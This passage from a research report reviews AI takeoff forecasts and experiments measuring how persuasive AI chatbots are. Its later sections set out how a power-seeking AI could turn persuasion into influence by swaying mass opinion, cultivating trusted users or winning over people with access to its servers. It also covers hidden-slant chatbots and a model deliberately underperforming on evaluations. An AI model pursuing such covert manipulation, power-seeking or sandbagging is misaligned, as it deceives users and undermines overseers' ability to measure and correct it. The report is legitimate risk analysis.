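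The group, now called the AI Futures Project, has revised its forecast several times. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had been progressing at about 65% of the pace in the story. If that continued, takeoff would last about a year and a half instead of one year, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, new data had raised the 65% estimate to about 75%. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts hardly changed in August.

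The November revision was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean an AI so good at research that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

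Those forecasts imply that the group thinks the step from the first system to the second could easily take only a few months. It considers the first likely to arrive during 2027 and gives the second roughly even odds of arriving by the end of that year.

The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which the group interprets as showing that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The model needs fixing, and the group has not yet worked out what went wrong. One of the new forecasts still uses it, but only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. That forecast gives the earliest median date for the superhuman researcher, February 2027. The simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their rough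 agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them rely on data from Anthropic.

Tadepalli's more basic objection, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), is that METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research, not whether an AI that is superhuman at AI research would soon be superhuman at everything else, which may depend on collecting data in other fields. People who expect a long transition usually doubt that step, so METR's findings give them little reason to change their minds. That seems right. The findings are a good reason to expect automated AI research sooner, but a much weaker reason to expect superintelligence soon afterward. Mowshowitz, who thinks the group has moved in the right direction but too far, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

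### How far apart are the forecasters?

In 2025, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029. The experts gave this a 20% chance and the superforecasters 8%. Both estimates look low now that METR has found one leading company progressing at about twice its earlier pace.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecasts when takeoff could begin. In *Automating AI Research*, he estimates a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. He thinks AI can't yet come up with radically new ideas but may not need to, because most progress comes from making systems larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at some of this work. On an Anthropic test of how much a model can speed up a small training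 program, the average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of four times. On another test, in which AI further trains a small model for particular tasks, the best systems scored about half as well as human teams.

An AI that can build its successor might build it slowly, or the successor might not be much better. Clark's 60% estimate is therefore compatible with a slow takeoff.

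The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. One reason was how fast AI had improved in areas such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

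Patel has long argued, and still believes, that AI models lack basic learning abilities that people have. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work. His forecast instead depends on automated research making a great deal of progress in a single year. If research judgement is much harder to learn than mathematics, that year may come much later.

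Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. He still gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo gives more than 50%, and the two agreed that the difference between their probabilities is not huge.

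A September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues carries weight mainly because the group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They think one is possible and urge governments to prepare, but they do not say how likely it is.

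Chan and colleagues base part of their case on the size of the workforce that AI could supply. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. On one set of research tasks, an AI used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a person a working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day could do the work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a factor of ten either way, their estimate is between 2 million and 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers AI companies employ now. This assumes that AI that matches experts costs no more to run than today's models.

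They have mixed evidence on whether computing power would hold this workforce back, no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, and no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow research down. Their calculation of a tenfold speed-up is also uncertain, because the 90% range for r extends below 1 in two of the three areas of AI research it uses. They add that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

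### Would there be a sudden jump?

These forecasts mostly extend trends, so they assume that AI will improve fairly smoothly, even if very quickly. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had earlier debated whether progress would be smooth, on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008 and in person in 2011.

Yudkowsky's main evidence, set out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), was human evolution. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce a brain like a chimpanzee's, but only a few million more to turn something like it into a human brain. If brains had become steadily harder to improve, the last stretch should have been the slowest. Instead, fairly small changes had enormous effects, and Yudkowsky expects the same of AI. He was much less sure how long an intelligence explosion would last. Davidson and Houlden quote his range as "months or years, or days or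 seconds".

Hanson replied that people overtook other apes mainly because they could copy one another. Each generation could then build on what the last had learned, so a modest difference in brains led to vastly greater abilities. If Hanson is right, the evolutionary jump is a poor guide to AI, because an AI trained on human writing starts with most of that accumulated knowledge. He also argued that useful innovations are mostly small and come from many places, so a single project is unlikely to get ahead of the rest of the world.

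Hanson has suggested that an economy run by machines could double in size every few weeks or months. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about whether one system would get far ahead of everyone else. If many companies shared in a fast transition, rivals could at least check one another, but people would have no more time to study the systems than if one system got far ahead.

Paul Christiano gave another reason to expect gradual change in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because many people are trying and even the worse version would be very valuable. So the world would already have changed a great deal when the powerful version arrived.

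In response to the argument from evolution, Christiano also argues that natural selection did not select apes for their ability in science or technology. It could have passed over easy changes that would have improved both, then made them quickly once they helped apes reproduce. AI developers constantly look for useful abilities, so they are less likely to miss a cluster of easy improvements.

Christiano defined "slow takeoff" as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be much faster than any in history. At recent growth rates of around 3% a year, output takes more than 20 years to double.

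His recent forecast is hard to reconcile with that definition. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary that, without any slowdown, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year". If that happened, superintelligence would arrive long before the world economy had doubled in four years. AI can improve step by step while the economy hardly has time to react, especially if companies first use their best systems for AI research.

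Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to work like the human brain, argues in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that the jump could be abrupt. He doubts that large language models will ever become superintelligent, and expects a different kind of AI to do so, one built around a learning algorithm like the brain's. Language models are useful even when mediocre, because they imitate what people have written. An AI that had to work everything out for itself might look unimpressive until its learning algorithm worked well, and soon afterwards it would be far beyond people. Byrnes guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research might separate the first impressive system of this kind from superintelligence. A team of 60 could do 30 person-years of work in six months.

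The progress of 2023 to 2026 is most relevant to Christiano's argument. According to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, which reviews the record up to July 2026, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at a fairly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. This progress required no breakthrough on the problems that sceptics had expected to block it, such as getting a model to keep learning after its training. Each leading model had slightly weaker predecessors that people could use and study, much as Christiano predicted. This is evidence against the idea that AI would stay unimpressive until one small project found what was missing.

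Gradual progress in AI's abilities can suddenly change what it is useful for. In October 2025, Karpathy called AI agents "slop". Two months later, he thought they were transforming programming. Wiblin attributes the change to errors at each step becoming rare enough for people to hand over long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any error ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish the task 13% of the time, while one that is right 99.5% of the time will finish it 61% of the time. Thresholds like this make Yudkowsky's expectation of abrupt effects more plausible, even if abilities grow gradually.

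The evidence on the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson is mixed. Several companies have stayed close in capability, and progress has taken huge amounts of data and capital, as Hanson would expect. But one general method has produced systems that can program, translate and prove theorems, which looks more like Yudkowsky's general intelligence than a large collection of specialised tools.

The record doesn't show what happens once AI does the research by itself, because people were still choosing most of the research directions throughout this period. A trend in language models also provides little evidence about Byrnes's claim, which is about a different kind of AI. The history of the Transformer is some evidence against him, because getting from its introduction in 2017 to ChatGPT took five years of further work and far more computing power. Byrnes can answer that this is how long it takes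 to build a good imitator of human writing, and that the next kind of AI will not be an imitator.

Near-human language models might also find the new algorithm. People would then have had years to study language models but very little time to study their replacements.

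## How well do AI systems persuade people in experiments?

Researchers can test the claim about large-scale manipulation more directly than the claim about takeoff. In the past few years, they have paid tens of thousands of people to chat with AI systems set up to change their minds. The best systems are now more persuasive in written conversation than world-champion debaters. How worrying that is depends on how much people's views change, how long the changes last, and whether they will grow as AI becomes more capable.

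### How the experiments work

Most of the experiments follow the same plan. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchange messages for about ten minutes with an AI instructed to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. A control group gives the same ratings but chats about something unrelated. If the people who talked to the persuasive AI end up 10 points closer to its side than the control group, the effect is 10 points. Some teams ask everyone again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect remains.

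An average shift of 10 points can mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in ten swung from complete opposition to complete support. Some researchers instead count how many people support a policy. A 20-point effect then means 20 more people in every hundred support the policy, and many of them may have moved only from just below the middle of the scale to just above it.

These experiments measure how persuasive an AI is once someone is talking to it, but not how often people would have such conversations. Researchers pay participants to read what the AI writes, while in ordinary life people could close the window. The experiments also can't test anything close to what critics fear, because no ethics committee would let researchers find out whether an AI can talk people into sabotage or turn them against friends who might dissuade them.

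### What makes an AI persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published the largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in *Science* in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The team collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the United Kingdom, who between them talked to 19 AI models about 707 political issues.

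The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people by 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 for reading a 200-word message it wrote. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for conversation, but their studies were smaller. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

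The team also compared different models, training methods and instructions.

| Change | Extra shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for a model's initial training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
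| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

In the training method behind these figures, the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, then chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. Training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%. It made a fairly small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so controls on the largest models would not stop people from getting persuasive AI. Training models to imitate the most persuasive conversations hardly helped.

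In some of the tests, the AI knew a participant's age, gender, education, politics and reasons for holding their view, but this never added more than one point. The small effect is surprising, since many people fear an AI that tailors its arguments to each person's weak spots. But it is weak evidence about how much personal information would help an AI that has talked to someone every day for a year.

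Of the eight sets of instructions, telling the AI to use facts worked best, and was 27% more effective than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to draw out the person's views first, or to appeal to their moral values, worked less well than that simple instruction. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think an AI persuades mainly through the number of checkable claims it makes. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points in people's views.

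The claims also became less accurate. Across the whole study, 81% of them were accurate, but the accuracy of the March 2025 GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use facts. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed, but 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

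The falsehoods don't seem to have persuaded people. When the team told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An AI may make false claims because it has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes and runs out of accurate ones.

The number of factual claims explains a lot about how persuasive some models are, but using more facts doesn't help every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instructions to newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people, measuring the share who supported a policy. The instructions made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive, but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations with more numbers and named sources were no more persuasive than others. Persuasion was most strongly associated with calls to action,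 such as urging someone to phone their representative, though an AI may do that mostly when the person is already starting to agree.

Opinions about candidates might be harder to change than opinions about policies, because voters have usually heard a lot about the candidates already. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish national elections. Each participant talked to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. More than 5,800 people took part, and another 500 discussed a local ballot measure, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*.

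The effects on candidate preference were larger than those typical of video advertisements, and Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the AI was better at winning over opponents than at strengthening supporters' preferences, and that factual claims worked better than talk about personality. Some of those claims were wrong, although the AI had instructions to be truthful. Nature Asia points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which could have made them more wary.

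Part of this team's evidence that facts matter comes from experiments that forbade the AI to use them. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make an AI argue worse in every respect, which would make facts seem more important than they are.

### AI against human persuaders

Older studies mostly found that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier experiments and found an overall difference of only 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. In an online experiment on US political polarisation, talking with an AI, talking with a paid human persuader and reading a plain text each reduced polarisation by roughly 10 percentage points.

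In other experiments, AI was more persuasive than people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had GPT-4 and people debate human opponents. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human persuaders in 64.4% of the cases where they were not equally persuasive, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). A later review, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), cites an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion. This appears to be the same result, because odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 64.4%.

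Human persuaders in such studies often have little reason to try hard. For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues therefore paid them for success. Participants earned money for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions. During the quiz, a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others.

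Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the rates were 46% for Claude and 35% for humans. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right, while participants paired with Claude got 55% right on questions where it tried to mislead them.

Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each question. Some participants stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, and afterwards they followed its advice 61% of the time instead of 73%. There was no such drop with human persuaders. The quiz had only ten questions, but the result suggests that an AI that repeatedly deceives the same people could lose their trust. A second model, DeepSeek v3, showed a similar decline and was not significantly more persuasive than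 people overall.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made the most demanding comparison so far in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They tested several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many then returned for eight hours of coaching, where they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

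| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to the debaters' speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14 |

In the experiments with the debaters, tournament winners and ordinary people, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Of the participants who at first opposed the position being argued, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person, depending on which group the persuader came from.

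The AI's lead seems to come from speed. A debater's typical reply had 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's had 294 words and appeared almost at once. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants' sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

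These results look much more ordinary than the baffling influence in Yudkowsky's air-conditioner comparison. For the same number of words, the AI argued about as well as the best debaters, and it won because it could make more arguments than a person has time to type. That speed is still an advantage, since nobody who wanted to manipulate people would slow the AI down.

The format also favored the AI. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, and the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers, which a real campaigner might do. Politicians, salespeople and negotiators might be more persuasive than debaters, especially face to face.

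AI has also done well against other kinds of human persuasion. Chen and colleagues compared it with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. On immigration, the AI models increased support by 20 percentage points and the video by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the AI models increased support by 13.6 points and the video by about 6, although the video figure is an adjusted estimate from an earlier experiment. People spent much longer with the AI than with the videos, so these results compare two campaign methods, not persuasive skill.

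In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual investment funds, one of which was plainly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of good choices by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as effective when it appeared as a bank's chatbot and participants knew the bank had an interest in their choice. Paid human advisers had significantly less influence.

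### From opinions to actions

An AI seeking power would need people to act for it, and changing their opinions might not be enough. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

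Telling the AI to give facts about the issue changed opinions most but increased signing least, by 16 points. Signing increased most, by 24 points, when the AI could combine facts with other techniques, such as asking for small commitments first or helping people plan exactly what they would do. Overall, the correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing was close to zero, but each experiment compared only 15 or 8 versions of the AI, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

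Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. For someone trying to gain power, getting sympathisers to act may be more useful than winning over opponents, and experiments that measure only opinions would not detect whether AI can do this.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also compared AI with professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the fundraisers' company had raised more than £800,000. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21 pence, and conversations with the fundraisers by 7 pence. When the team offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

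People give up very little when they sign a petition or make a small gift, so these experiments are weak evidence that an AI could get people to risk their jobs, savings or freedom.

### Repeated contact

Most of the change in opinion also wears off. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants about the same political issues again five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An AI could counteract this by talking to people repeatedly, as a popular chatbot already does.

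In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters, who used it for everyday tasks for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the ordinary version and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them.

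The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (about 1 point on a 100-point scale), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (about 12 points). The second effect is close to those in other experiments, so the chatbot's models could persuade people, but they had few chances to during the eight weeks. The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, even though the team added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings.

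Lack of opportunity only partly explains the small effect. Even among people who received the hidden arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose ordinary use gave the chatbot more openings heard its arguments more than twice as often as those with few openings, but they were no more persuaded, and the weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is probably much less persuasive than a real argument. People also rated the chatbot as more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to keep using it.

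This is the best evidence against the idea that a chatbot could quietly change its users' politics, but the chatbot was deliberately restrained. It had instructions to mention basic income at most once in a relevant conversation, and the team had not trained its models for persuasion. A more capable AI might be better at steering conversations towards its subject, choosing whom to target and hiding what it was doing. It could also pursue a broader aim than one policy, such as making people trust it. Velez and colleagues think a company that pushed harder would be easier to catch, since outsiders could compare its chatbot's answers to the same questions over time. That is a good check on a product with one set of instructions for everyone, but it would work less well against an AI that treated each user differently.

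### Does persuasion rise with general ability?

If AI systems become much more persuasive as their general ability improves, a near-human system might be dangerously persuasive even if current systems are not.

There is some evidence that more capable models are more persuasive. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same further training, each tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added 1.8 points to its persuasive effect. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 Anthropic study in which each generation of models was more persuasive than the last. When Velez and colleagues tested their chatbot's two models separately, one conversation with Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinions by 0.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek V3.2.

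Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made AI substantially more persuasive. In an earlier experiment, an older model had done no better than campaign advertisements. Their own two experiments allow a rough check, because both tested Grok 4. In the first, in August 2025, three other models outperformed Grok 4 on the minimum wage by an average of 1.2 percentage points. In the second, in November, newer models from the same three companies outperformed it by 4.2 points. By this report's calculation, the lead grew by 3 points, with a standard error of about 2. The second experiment also included arguments on both sides of the issue, while the first included only one side, so the increase is only weak evidence of progress.

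A more capable model can be less persuasive. Grok 4 scored about twice as well as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but was generally the least persuasive model in both experiments. Among the commercial models in the *Science* study, size had no reliable effect on persuasiveness. GPT-4.5 took, by the team's estimate, more than five times as much computing power to train as GPT-4o, but was less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

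The persuasiveness of single messages may have plateaued even earlier. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes a comparison of 24 models in which fairly small ones matched human writers, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than people.

If the trend of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power continued, doubling the effect of the leading models in the *Science* study, from 10.6 points to about 21, would take several million times as much computing power. This extends the trend far beyond the data, but it suggests that more computing power alone won't produce an extremely persuasive AI soon. Training methods could do more. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o added 3.5 points in seven months, as much as the trend would give for more than a hundredfold increase in computing power. An AI that sped up AI research could presumably find more such improvements,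 especially if somebody wanted a more persuasive system.

Persuading people by making more claims seems to have a limit, at least in written arguments. In the contest with the debaters, going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. Another threefold increase would mean more than a hundred claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, which the AI could easily write but few people could take in. An AI whose main advantage is speed may therefore have little more to gain from it, and further gains would have to come from choosing better things to say.

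Coached elite debaters moved opinions by only 5 points more than ordinary people did, and individuals within each group differed little. If so much skill and practice adds only 5 points, an AI slightly more skilled than the best debaters should persuade only slightly better than they do, apart from its advantage in speed. This is a good reason to doubt that near-human AI would suddenly be able to control people through conversation.

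But that reason comes from short chats about policy. Skill may matter much more in a relationship that lasts for months, where a persuader can learn what someone wants, earn their trust and wait until they are vulnerable. Experiments with today's systems also can't show what would happen far above the human range, where Yudkowsky's argument mainly applies. Researchers can repeat the experiments with each new model, though, and should be able to detect any sharp rise in persuasiveness from one generation to the next unless the model deliberately underperforms.

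## Could persuasion by AI give it power over large numbers of people?

An AI could turn persuasion into power in at least three ways. It could shift the opinions of a whole population, so that voters or protesters advance its goals. It could become a companion or adviser that many people trust enough to do what it suggests. Or it could win over a few people who already have power, or who have access to something it needs, such as the computers it runs on.

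To shift mass opinion, an AI would have to reach a large part of the population with arguments whose effects last, and it would need something like an election to turn opinions into power. If people came to depend on the AI, that would give it power only if they followed its advice even when doing so meant giving something up, and only if the advice served a goal of the AI's own. Winning over a few people would mean reaching far fewer, but the AI would have to find the right ones and persuade them before anyone raised the alarm.

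### How far could mass opinion move?

We can roughly estimate how far an AI would shift a population's average opinion by multiplying the share of people it reaches by how far it moves them and how much of that effect lasts. Suppose 10% of adults have a conversation that moves them 8 points on a 100-point scale, and 40% of the effect lasts, which is roughly what experiments have found after a month. Average opinion then moves by 0.1 × 8 × 0.4, or 0.32 points. If half of adults have the conversation, it moves by 1.6 points. If only 15% of the effect lasts, as in the contest with elite debaters after five to ten months, these shifts fall to 0.12 and 0.6 points.

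Researchers have now measured some of these inputs. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults in October. About half of adults use chatbots, but only 8% were using them for information about the elections. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports that a chatbot immediately raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, and that support was still about 5 points higher a month later.

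They also tested how many people would choose to talk to a persuasive chatbot. They showed 8,253 Facebook and Instagram users an advertisement offering a dollar for a conversation, and 73 of them sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to half of American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 votes.

The table combines these inputs with results from Velez and colleagues, who found that hidden persuasion shifted support for a basic income by 1 percentage point and a single open argument shifted it by 21. The population figures were calculated for this report, except for the advertising estimate. The first two rows are in points on an opinion scale, and the rest are in percentage points of support.

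| Who talks to the AI | Share of adults | Shift among them at first | Shift that lasts | Shift in the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of adults | 10% | 8 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Half of adults | 50% | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| People who see an advertisement and respond | 0.4% | 13 | 5 | 0.02 |
| Everyone who asks a chatbot about the election | 8% | 13 | 5 | 0.4 |
| All chatbot users, with hidden persuasion | 50% | 1 | not measured | 0.5 at first |
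| All chatbot users, with one open argument | 50% | 21 | about 8 | 4 |

The effect in the last row would transform politics, but nobody knows how to get half the population to sit through an argument with a chatbot. That row also uses the rate of fading from Chen and colleagues, because Velez and colleagues did not measure it. The effect of hidden persuasion on support is so uncertain that it could be zero.

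Even the smaller shifts could matter in a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But an AI that decided an election would still be far from controlling the population. It would need a winner who served it rather than their own aims, and that winner would still have to deal with courts, legislatures and the next election.

Persuasion by chatbot isn't obviously cheap, either. Chen and colleagues estimate that it costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. But they assumed that advertisements work only 1% as well in real life as in an experiment, the lowest guess among 12 experts, and that chatbots lose none of their effect. With the experts' median guess of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. A newer chatbot with one and a half times the effect would still cost more than $30.

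### What the estimate leaves out

Many people won't listen to a chatbot about politics. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults, found that 56% never use chatbots to learn about politics and 63% are uncomfortable with letting one help them choose a candidate. People who do discuss politics with chatbots are probably the most politically engaged, and Velez and colleagues point out that such people are usually the hardest to persuade. Multiplying the average effect by the number of users may therefore overstate the total effect.

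The AI would also have rivals. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), campaign strategists have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points, so that chatbots give more favourable answers about their candidates. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that use AI to exchange texts with voters, sometimes to persuade them. If equally persuasive AI systems argue for both sides, their effects largely cancel out. Mass persuasion is more dangerous if one system is far ahead of the others, or if copies of the same system run in many companies' products.

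Repeated contact might make the effect larger, although Velez and colleagues saw no growth over eight weeks. In conversations where their chatbot mentioned basic income, it typically wrote only 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open argument. In a separate test, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present social media favourably. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about half as much as the open argument about basic income, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. So a hidden slant can work when people want to discuss the subject.

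Finally, the estimate covers opinions, not actions. An AI that wanted street protests could mobilise people who already agreed with it, as in the petition experiments. The techniques that Hackenburg and colleagues compared in those experiments differed little in how many people they got to sign. They think this suggests that the main difficulty is getting people to talk to the AI at all, not finding the right technique.

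### Campaigns, and control of what a billion people read

Political campaigns face the same difficulties and mostly fail to overcome them. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate was that contact had no effect, on average, on whom Americans vote for in general elections. Some early contact changed minds, but the effect had faded by election day. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 experiments with presidential campaign advertisements. On average, an advertisement changed people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot had an effect of about the same size.

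By the time of a general election, most voters know which party they prefer and have heard from both sides. Campaigns have more effect in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can rely less on party labels. An AI would therefore be most persuasive on questions where the parties haven't yet taken clear positions. Kalla also worked on the studies by Velez and by Chen, so much of the evidence that persuasion is weak in real life comes from one researcher and a few collaborators.

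One reply is that a company whose chatbot has a billion users is in a much better position to persuade people than a campaign is. It doesn't have to buy their attention, because they come to it with questions, and it decides which facts they see. Nobody else sees the answers, so no opponent can reply to them.

Biased news offers a partial test of mass persuasion. In a 2007 paper, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns where cable companies had introduced Fox News by 2000 with similar towns where they hadn't. They estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. That is more than most campaigns achieve and enough to decide a close election, but it is less than one voter in a hundred. A chatbot might do better because it can answer each person's objections, but it would also have to avoid being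 obvious. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users noticed almost at once.

A subtle slant would be harder to spot, but even the one in the eight-week experiment put people off slightly. Users can switch in a country with several chatbots, but not where the government allows only one, and there rivals can't counter what it says. Experiments in democracies provide little evidence about how persuasion would work under such a government.

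### Chatbots in the 2026 elections

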